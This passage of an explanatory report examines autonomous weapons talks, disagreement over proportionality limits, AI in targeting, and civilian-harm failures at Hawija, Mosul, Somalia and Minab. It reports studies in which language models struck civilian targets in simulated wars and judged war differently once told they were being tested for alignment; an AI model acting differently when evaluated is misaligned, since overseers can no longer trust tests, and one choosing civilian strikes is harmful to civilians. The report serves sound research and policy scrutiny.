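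A commander who sets limits in advance could probably satisfy this draft text, but Sari finds two ways to read it. On the first, human involvement is only a means of complying with the law, so any division of work that achieves compliance is acceptable. On the second, the text reserves certain assessments for people, so a machine may not make them however well it performs. The draft does not list which tasks an army may leave to machines. Several delegations complained that the notion was vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

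Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition put the group's report in doubt on the last day of its talks. The group still adopted the report by consensus that day, 4 September, as its chair later told a UN preparatory committee. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report heavily watered down. The June draft therefore shows what delegations were negotiating over the summer, but what they accepted may differ.

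The CCW's review conference had to decide in November what to do with the report. The legal news service Jurist summarises the main positions:

- **United States:** voluntary, non-binding norms rather than immediate treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia:** existing IHL already covers autonomous weapons, and the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama:** a legally binding protocol to the CCW.
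- **ICRC:** an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first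 and the second had been deleted.

The conference closed on 21 November and gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

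A binding protocol could oblige every party to restrict how long a weapon may search, where, and for what, whereas under a non-binding framework each army would go on choosing its own limits, subject to the general law. Any single party can still block a protocol in 2028, and Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did that for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

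## Whether experts agree on what counts as excessive

A program that decides whether civilian harm would be excessive needs a standard. If officers and lawyers who considered the same attack gave nearly the same answer, programmers could build the program to reproduce their answers, but if the answers differed widely, somebody would have to choose whose judgement to copy.

### Agreement on the principle but not on the number

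De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, an experiment published in the European Journal of International Law, tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. They considered two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The researchers assessed the answers in three ways:

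- Convergence: do the experts' answers lie reasonably close together?
- Sensitivity: do the answers change with the facts that ought to matter?
- Robustness: do the answers resist bias?

The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the lay people, did well on sensitivity. But neither expert group reached reasonable convergence. De Wijze and colleagues concluded that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when the warring parties try to follow it.

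Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing piece as a coefficient that would turn military value into a number of permitted casualties:

permitted civilian casualties = coefficient × military value

He had hoped experts would help find the coefficient, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be". Suppose a target is worth 10 on some invented scale. An officer with a coefficient of 0.2 would accept up to two casualties, and one with 1.5 would accept up to fifteen. Both would pass a test of sensitivity, because both would accept more casualties for a more valuable target, but they would disagree about every strike on this target expected to cause between three and fifteen casualties.

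The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who worked on the study and helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, said that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of such casualties than their "international counterparts", although the only other officers in the study were American. The survey predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023, and survey answers are weak evidence of what either army does in combat.

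Survey respondents lack much of what a commander normally has, such as a legal adviser, rules of engagement and sometimes a casualty cut-off value. Officers may therefore agree more in practice than they did in the experiment. But much of that agreement would come from policy, which a government can change, and programmers would learn little from it about what "excessive" means.

Lawyers have also argued about whether surveys of lay people are useful here. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, defends them, arguing that weighing human life against military gain "is not a technical military" judgement and that civilian politicians make some of these decisions in certain armed forces. The experiment gives this argument some support, because expertise seems to have helped people see which facts matter but did not lead them to agree on how many deaths a target is worth. That weakens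 the case for letting officers or lawyers choose the number a program uses without public debate.

### How little the courts have settled

Courts could narrow the range by deciding enough cases, but they have decided very few. The best-known attempt at a numerical rule comes from the ICTY's trial of Ante Gotovina, the Croatian general in charge of the shelling of four towns in August 1995. The rule concerned whether the gunners had aimed at military targets at all, a question that comes before proportionality.

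The trial judges wanted to infer this from where the shells had landed. For that they needed to know how far a shell might stray from its target, and they heard three witnesses:

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, and 18 to 60 m more for each outside factor, such as wind |
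| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m would be acceptable |

The judges accepted that the gunners had aimed at a lawful target if a shell landed within 200 metres of it, and they treated any shell that landed further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. They convicted Gotovina of taking part in a plan to drive Serb civilians out of the region and sentenced him to 24 years in prison, as Voudouri recounts in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, a case study for the ICRC.

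The appeals chamber of the ICTY (2012) rejected the 200-metre standard because no witness had suggested that figure and the trial judges had not explained how they reached it. The trial judges had also used it for all four towns, although the distance from the guns varied by as much as eight kilometres and the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns. According to the ICTY transcript, the appeals judges all agreed that the trial judges had made an error.

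Lawyers and judges in the Gotovina case disagreed about whether shells that landed far from known targets in Knin had been aimed unlawfully. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 of the recorded impacts would count as stray if the margin of error were 400 metres. The prosecutors replied that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any known target, too far to be a reasonable margin of error. The majority held that without a reliable margin, and with military vehicles moving through Knin, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. The court acquitted Gotovina, with two judges dissenting.

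The trial judges "never deviated" from 200 metres, but the appeals chamber objected that they had no evidence for the number and gave no reasons for it. The chamber did not object to using numbers, and it took no position on how accurate a weapon must be to be lawful. An expert with data on the guns, the weather and the distances could have worked out a defensible margin for each town. Nobody can work out a casualty cap the same way, because test firings can't establish how many deaths would be justified to destroy a rocket launcher.

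The trial judges made one finding on proportionality, that Croatian shelling of areas of Knin where Milan Martić, the leader of the Krajina Serbs, might have been created a risk to civilians that was excessive compared with the military advantage. The appeals chamber gave this finding little weight, noting that the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of the advantage and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The second criticism is questionable because the rule concerns *expected* harm, although actual casualties can be evidence of what an attacker should have expected.

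The appeals chamber then found it unnecessary to decide whether the attack on Martić was disproportionate. The trial judges had also declined to decide whether the attack on Knin as a whole was disproportionate. A programmer looking for a worked example would therefore learn that judges must assess the military advantage concretely, but not how much civilian harm that advantage would have justified.

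Twelve years earlier, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor had expected commanders to disagree in close cases and agree in clear ones, but it did not estimate how many cases would be clear. It named "national military histories" as one source of disagreement, which fits the later difference between American and Israeli officers. The committee estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. It found no incident it thought the prosecutor needed to investigate, so the review led to no trial in which judges might have said more about the rule.

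The review also shows a dispute about whether to add up the harm from separate attacks. An ICTY trial chamber had suggested in its January 2000 Kupreškić judgment that a series of attacks might break the law together even if each one fell into a grey area. The committee answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating. It understood the judges to mean that one should compare all the civilian victims with the goals of the whole campaign. A programmer would have to choose between these views, for example by deciding whether the harm from the first nine strikes on a town should lower the limit for the tenth.

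### Language models in simulated wars

An army could also use a language model to judge proportionality instead of writing a rule. The model would have learned from a lot of text about the law, including disagreements over it. Researchers have begun to test how such models choose targets, but the tests show more about whether the models attack civilians than about how they weigh incidental harm.

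In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model's crises were split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn, or 252 in total. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

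| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The models differed much more over civilian targets than over dual-use ones. Region made little difference to how often they struck civilian targets.

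Drinkall also gave each kind of strike on a dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of casualties, based on the average of three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the values were fixed, the models must have moved towards targets with higher casualty values as the crisis went on. An assessment based on a single question would miss this change.

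These results are a reason to worry about distinction, the rule against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but they cannot show whether a model judges proportionality well. Drinkall assigned no casualty figure to strikes on military targets, so bombing an airbase beside a school would add nothing to the measured harm. The scores also leave out military advantage, so a model would get the same score for destroying a vital bridge as for destroying a useless one.

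Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged the models to attack. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether officers playing the same game would have done better or worse. The three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, though the method could still show differences between them.

Drinkall describes another 2025 test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models plainly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often the models refused. Refusing to bomb a hospital is a useful minimum, but a model could refuse every such order and still give bad advice about a lawful target with civilians nearby. Drinkall argues for testing these less obvious cases too.

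*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) concerns the decision to start a war, which falls under different law from targeting. The researchers asked models to rate their willingness to order a war from 0 to 100. They set five features of the war, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to either "low" or "high". The average difference in score between wars with high and low civilian losses measures how sensitive a model is to those losses. This resembles the sensitivity test in the experiment on officers and academics and has the same limitation, because a model's scores can change with the number of civilian deaths without showing how many would be too many.

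For half of the comparison, the researchers added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. This changed how the models judged war. An army that tested a model under obvious test conditions might therefore learn little about the advice it would give in a real operation.

### If there is no agreed answer to copy

Opponents of automation can argue that there is no correct answer to put into the software. A program trained on American officers' answers would probably permit more civilian deaths than one trained on Israeli officers' answers, and the treaty does not specify whose answers to use. Averaging them might produce a limit that neither group would accept. Maathuis avoided this problem by having programs reproduce the rules or verdicts of a few chosen experts, but other experts might have answered differently.

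Disagreement alone does not prove there is no right answer. Two doctors can disagree about a patient who has only one disease, and a later test can show which of them was right. However, no later discovery would show which officer gave civilian deaths the right weight against military advantage. The law may also allow a range of answers, so an officer who would accept five deaths and one who would accept twelve could both be acting reasonably.

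People who disagree about the limit can still agree about many strikes. Suppose four officers would accept at most 2, 5, 12 and 30 civilian deaths to destroy the same launcher. All four would approve a strike expected to kill one person and refuse one expected to kill forty. They would disagree only about strikes expected to kill between 3 and 30. A program could copy their shared answers outside that range without choosing among their limits. How much their disagreement matters in practice depends on how many real strikes fall inside the range, which an experiment with two scenarios cannot show.

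Supporters of automation can use the same four officers to argue for a published rule. If one officer would stop at 2 deaths and another at 30, whether a family lives may depend on who is on duty. A single published limit would give people in similar danger the same protection, and outsiders could see and challenge it, which they can't do when each officer applies a private limit. One drawback is that an enemy who knows the limit can work out how many civilians to keep beside a launcher to protect it.

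A program could apply the same limit consistently and still be wrong. Suppose the right limit in some case was 10 deaths. Four officers with limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 would be wrong by 4 deaths on average. A program with a limit of 10 would always be right, but one with a limit of 20 would be wrong by 10 every time. An army could easily check that a program gave the same answer to the same case twice, but both programs would pass. To tell them apart, the army would need to know the right limit, and the experts cannot agree on that.

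Language models may not even be consistent. Drinkall found that GPT-4o struck civilian targets in some simulations and not in others, although all the simulations for a given region began from the same scenario. An army that replaced its officers with several such models, or changed supplier, could also replace variation between officers with variation between models. Drinkall therefore describes choosing a model as choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

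Some people who worked on the experiment or responded to it would stop looking for a number. Three who worked on it argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that such wide disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on whether they can give practical guidance. These three turn instead to virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the steps an army takes before deciding to attack and on how it investigates civilian harm afterwards.

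Cohen's approach would let reviewers check, for example, whether officers looked for a less harmful way to attack, even without an agreed limit on harm. Software could help by recording the steps officers took. But the law forbids excessive harm however carefully an army reached its decision, and two officers who followed every step could still disagree about whether thirty deaths were too many.

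## How well estimates have matched actual harm

A commander or a program must forecast civilian harm before weighing it against military advantage. If the forecast is badly wrong, even a careful comparison will be wrong too. Official inquiries into two air strikes in Iraq, at Hawija in 2015 and in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul in 2017, give enough detail to compare the planners' forecasts with what happened. In each case, the planners expected few or no civilian casualties, and at least 70 civilians died.

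### The estimate for Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed sheds in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) was turning armoured vehicles into car bombs. The explosives inside went off and wrecked much of the surrounding area. The Dutch government later appointed a commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), which reconstructed how the estimate of civilian harm was made.

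American planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs. This plan gave a "high" result at Level 5, the casualty estimate, and the coalition's casualty cut-off value was then zero. The planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs with casings that throw fewer fragments, and the result fell to "low". They still expected damage to neighbouring industrial buildings, some only 12 metres away. They expected one civilian casualty, the guard at the site, in a daytime strike and none at night.

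The lighter bombs reduced the harm that the bombs themselves would do, but not the danger from the explosives in the sheds, which the estimate left out because the method excludes secondary explosions. According to The Intercept (2022), the factory held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material, which is over twenty times the combined nominal weight of the six bombs. The commission could not establish exactly what was there. Several people described tankers arriving shortly before the strike, but nobody could say for certain what they carried.

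The explosion destroyed 136 buildings and severely damaged another 127, according to the US military's *Executive Summary* (2015) of its investigation. The Dutch and American governments use a figure of about 70 civilian deaths. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed 119 people affected by the strike, puts the number at at least 85.

Some of the danger was visible beforehand. Three residential districts formed a half-circle around the site, and people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone. According to the US investigators' memorandum, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA agreed that ISIS was probably using the sheds but noted a risk of collateral damage because of the adjacent residential neighbourhood. Surveillance had detected home-made explosives about six times, for a few minutes each time, but had not established how much there was.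 Thirteen sets of images taken between December 2014 and April 2015 showed activity inside the site on only three occasions. The commission could not find out whether anyone had studied how civilians moved around the surrounding streets.

The error affected the legal judgement as well as the casualty figure, because an estimate of zero civilian deaths left little to weigh against the military advantage. The American board that approved the target expected its destruction to "moderately degrade" ISIS's ability to make car bombs for its offensive in the area. A moderate advantage is easily enough to justify damaging some warehouses, but a commander who expected 70 civilian deaths would have had a hard decision to make.

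Officers from US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, told the commission that Hawija was an outlier. US forces had struck many bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan without causing explosions on that scale. That record is a fair reason to think such a disaster unlikely, but not to leave it out of the estimate. Suppose one bomb factory in a hundred holds enough explosive to kill 70 neighbours and the others harm nobody. Each strike then has an expected harm of 0.7 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 70 people. A commander would want to know both figures, and an estimate of zero leaves them out.

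### What the Dutch officers could check

Each country in the coalition had a "red card holder", an officer who could refuse a strike on its behalf. The two Dutch red card holders at the air operations centre in Qatar were both pilots. They could accept strikes rated up to "low" at Level 5, but had to refuse anything higher or consult their superiors. The switch to lighter bombs therefore changed both the expected number of casualties and who had to consider the strike.

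The officers also had limited access to the intelligence. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence that they withhold from other allies, and Dutch officers saw some of it only at the approval stage. Both officers remembered the target as being in an industrial area, not a residential one. They did move the attack from 9 p.m. to around midnight, which the commission considered careful.

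They had no intelligence specialist beside them to judge how reliable the information was. The Dutch legal adviser was in Jordan and did not start work in Qatar until the end of June, after the strike. Denmark had sent an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start, and a Danish official told the commission that the Danes usually based their refusals of missions on that officer's assessment. The power to refuse a mission is a weak safeguard if the person who holds it cannot independently test the estimate.

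In May 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the risk of secondary explosions, using the estimated quantity of explosives and experience from earlier strikes. The commission found no sign of such an assessment, and the two officers said they had not made one. Nobody seems to have estimated the quantity of explosives beforehand, and the defence ministry had never systematically analysed the earlier strikes.

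### What the Netherlands later accepted

The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives, and that at least 70 civilians died as a result. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) restates its findings that Dutch and American personnel should have known people lived in the industrial zone, and that the American commander knowingly took a risk because he put great weight on stopping the car bombs. The Netherlands had also taken a conscious risk by sending officers to Qatar without legal and intelligence support.

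The Sorgdrager commission called the Dutch compensation projects in Hawija "too little, too late". The Dutch cabinet responded to the commission's report in a letter to parliament of 14 March 2025, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager*. The letter makes detailed commitments to do more to reduce civilian harm, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. PAX reports that the defence minister also apologised for the incorrect information that parliament had received for years.

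During a visit to nearby Kirkuk in January 2026, the minister apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", as Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* reports, but ruled out individual payments to all the victims. The apology covers the missed explosives but does not obviously cover the commission's finding that officials knew they were taking a risk.

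A Dutch pilot filmed the area again on the morning after the strike. The defence ministry told the commission that the recording had been judged irrelevant and was overwritten a day later. In March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry found the recording at an air base in Leeuwarden. It shows destruction and damage well beyond the sheds, including in the neighbouring residential districts.

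### The house in al-Jadidah

The al-Jadidah strike took place during the battle for Mosul, as Iraqi special forces advanced street by street with coalition air support. At 8.24 in the morning on 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped one guided bomb on a house from which two ISIS snipers were firing at the Iraqi forces. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) gives the findings of the US inquiry led by Isler, then an air force brigadier general.

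The bomb was a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class weapon containing 192 pounds of explosive. The officer who approved the strike chose a delay fuze and expected the effects to stay on the second floor, where the snipers were. Engineers later calculated that such a bomb should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building, with all the damage at the front of that floor.

Instead, the house collapsed. The inquiry found that ISIS had stored explosives at the back of the second floor. It conservatively estimated the amount at more than four times the bomb's own charge, which would be at least 768 pounds. Investigators found residues at the site that a GBU-38 does not leave, and a crater away from the point where the bomb entered. The explosion killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. Witnesses and journalists reported another 36 people who may have been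 in the building, but the inquiry could not determine what happened to them.

Iraqi soldiers had been watching the area for three days and could see the house directly, but neither they nor coalition surveillance saw the civilians go in. ISIS had driven families out of their homes nearby, and a well-known neighbour had invited them to shelter with him. ISIS fighters had knocked holes through the walls between houses to move about unseen.

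Isler concludes that the approving officer did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted their presence. But coalition surveillance had seen ISIS forcing families out of their homes. An analyst with time to follow them might have found out where they went, or at least warned that nearby houses could be full. Time was short, though. The strike was the sixth of 81 the coalition carried out that day in support of the Iraqi forces.

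That number also shows how misleading a simple accuracy rate can be. Suppose the other 80 strikes harmed no civilians and planners had forecast no harm from any of the 81. The forecasts would have been right almost 99 per cent of the time while missing all 105 deaths. Anyone judging an estimation method therefore needs to know how large its worst errors are, as well as how often it is right.

Both disasters seem to have come from missing information rather than bad arithmetic. Nobody had entered the explosives or, in al-Jadidah, the people, so software that ran the same calculation faster would have produced the same low forecasts. A program might have helped if it had warned that a car-bomb factory is likely to contain a lot of explosives, or prompted someone to find out where the evicted families were.

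Correct information can also go out of date. Planners estimated the damage from another Dutch strike, in Mosul, seven weeks before the attack, according to Just Security. They believed ISIS members and their families were living in the building. By the time of the attack, those occupants had apparently gone, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. Nobody in the building survived. The Dutch defence ministry's *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026) recommends that planners consider how long ago the intelligence was last updated.

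### Strikes that nobody investigates on the ground

Planners can improve a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but only if somebody finds out what happened. Suppose an army forecasts no civilian deaths from any of 100 strikes, and ten of the strikes kill five people each. If investigators learn about only two of those ten, the records show 10 deaths and not 50:

recorded deaths per strike = actual deaths per strike × share of deaths found = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

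If engineers used these records to correct a program, it would forecast only a fifth of the real harm. They could not fix this by multiplying the figures by five, because they would not know what share of deaths the records included unless somebody had investigated the other strikes.

Aerial video can show a collapsed roof but not the people under it. Larry Lewis of CNA, a US military research organisation, studied air strikes in Afghanistan that were already known to have harmed civilians. He found that aerial assessments had usually missed the civilian casualties that investigators later confirmed on the ground. Because he studied only these strikes, his finding doesn't show how often air strikes harm civilians.

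A much larger set of records covers the air war in Iraq and Syria. In December 2021 the New York Times published journalist Azmat Khan's review of more than 1,300 confidential US assessments of reported civilian casualties. Khan also visited nearly 100 of the strike sites. The military had often rejected reports because its video showed no civilians, even when the footage was short. The review shows repeated mistakes, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate for the whole campaign because the files cover only strikes that someone reported and Khan could not visit a random sample.

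The research organisation RAND concluded in 2022 that US military intelligence concentrates on the enemy, which leaves fewer resources for understanding where civilians are. The American officers who spoke to the Hawija commission described a similar shortage in the war against ISIS, when they could rarely watch a site for long unless it was a particularly valuable target.

A recorded death is of little use for checking an estimate unless it can be matched to a strike. The United States added 70 civilian casualties from Hawija to its running total in April 2017, but its monthly reports did not list the incident itself until December 2019 because of what the US defence secretary called an administrative error.

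In Somalia, the US military has counted far fewer civilian casualties than outside groups have. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, thought the number of civilian deaths could be up to 6,800 per cent higher, or about 138. Amnesty International had documented 14 civilian casualties in five strikes, according to PRI (2019). Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) quoted the command's response that its intelligence methods were "not available to non-military organizations".

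That reply has some merit, since the military may know that a man whose neighbours call him a farmer was a fighter. But the neighbours may know who else was in the house. Neither count is reliable enough to check a forecast against unless it draws on evidence from both.

Outsiders now have less information for comparing estimates with actual harm. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). The Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work (Turse, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). An assistant can help people read existing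 reports faster, but it cannot make up for information that was never collected.

The Pentagon still releases some information about civilian harm. In a 2026 report required by Congress, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

### Somalia after Project Maven

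Somalia was also one of the first places where the US military used AI to look for targets. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage and later combined this with other data in a single system for planning attacks. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of the harm before and after Maven arrived. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) dates Maven's introduction at an air base in Somalia to December 2017, relying on journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme.

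Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The table's last row divides deaths by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

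Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily have arisen by chance, since it compares about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153.

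The figures do not show that the software caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased the harm without AI. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it.

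Maven might still have contributed to the rise in civilian deaths by helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes. More targets can mean more deaths overall, even if each strike becomes no more dangerous. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) states that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to claims that it did, but the same lack of data makes it impossible to rule out that harm would have risen further without the software.

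Most reports on how well Maven recognised objects concern old versions. Manson writes that the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent, though Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and much less often in snow. These figures are poor evidence about the models in use in 2026.

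Even an up-to-date detection rate would be a poor measure of civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software's detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle, even if the military was wrong about who was inside, as Barakat's account implies.

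### What better sensing could change, and how to test it

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". There is a reasonable case for this claim. During the war against ISIS, analysts rarely had time to watch ordinary targets for long. Software that can review weeks of footage might detect families entering a house, or a tanker arriving at a factory the day before a strike. It could also update a population figure taken from a table, and warn a commander that an estimate is seven weeks old.

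Software could also help after a strike. The Dutch report on Mosul suggests monitoring local media and other outside sources for signs of civilian harm, and language models can read these sources in many languages. Planners could then learn about more of their mistakes. People hiding under a roof would still be hard to detect, and families in an area without journalists or a telephone signal might never be mentioned in these sources.

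To find out whether such tools improve estimates, an army would need to keep the following for every strike:

- The forecast made before the attack, with a range and not just a single number, and the age of the information behind it.
- Which software the planners used, and for what.
- The rules of engagement and the type of target, so that reviewers can compare like with like.
- The harm that occurred, according to investigators who did not plan the strike.

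Investigators could not visit every site, but they could visit a random sample that included strikes nobody had complained about. Reviewers could then group those strikes by forecast risk and check how many in each group had harmed civilians. If the forecasts were accurate, about one in ten strikes with a forecast 10 per cent chance of harming civilians would have done so.

Comparing strikes planned with and without the software would take more data than Airwars had for Somalia. Suppose one strike in seven harms civilians without the software and one in fourteen with it. Reviewers would need about 290 strikes in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large an improvement, by a standard calculation. Both groups of strikes would also have to be planned under the same rules, as could happen if the army introduced the software in some units before others.

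The total number of civilian deaths matters as well as the number per strike. If the software halved the deaths per strike but led the army to carry out three times as many strikes, 50 percent more civilians would die.

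## The Minab school strike and errors in target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US intelligence database still listed the school as a military site. The target itself was a mistake, whereas at Hawija and al-Jadidah planners correctly identified the targets but failed to identify explosives or people nearby. US forces were using AI extensively to plan the campaign, and people have since cited the strike both as a warning about automated targeting and as an argument for more of it.

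### The school and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some of its pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 on the morning of the strike, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The staff decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents, but many pupils were still there when the missiles hit.

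The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles, and munitions experts identified one in a video of the attack on the neighbouring base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the school compound and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school.

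Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. By 11 March, Iranian state media had reported at least 175 deaths, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). CNN later quoted them as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of US senators cited at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, and said this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

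Airwars spent months checking names and puts the death toll between 157 and 168. It has identified 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff, which makes the figure of 14 adults hard to believe. The Associated Press describes 168 as the state media's count of all the dead, which fits the names better than a count of 168 children.

### How the building stayed on the target list

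The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The site also lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public. Lines for a sports field appeared on the paved yard, and the walls turned blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. According to the New York Times, the DIA still coded the school building as a military target when it passed the information to US Central Command (Centcom), whose officers created the coordinates for the strike. The Washington Post's sources were less sure what the planners thought they were hitting; one said a factory, and another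 mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

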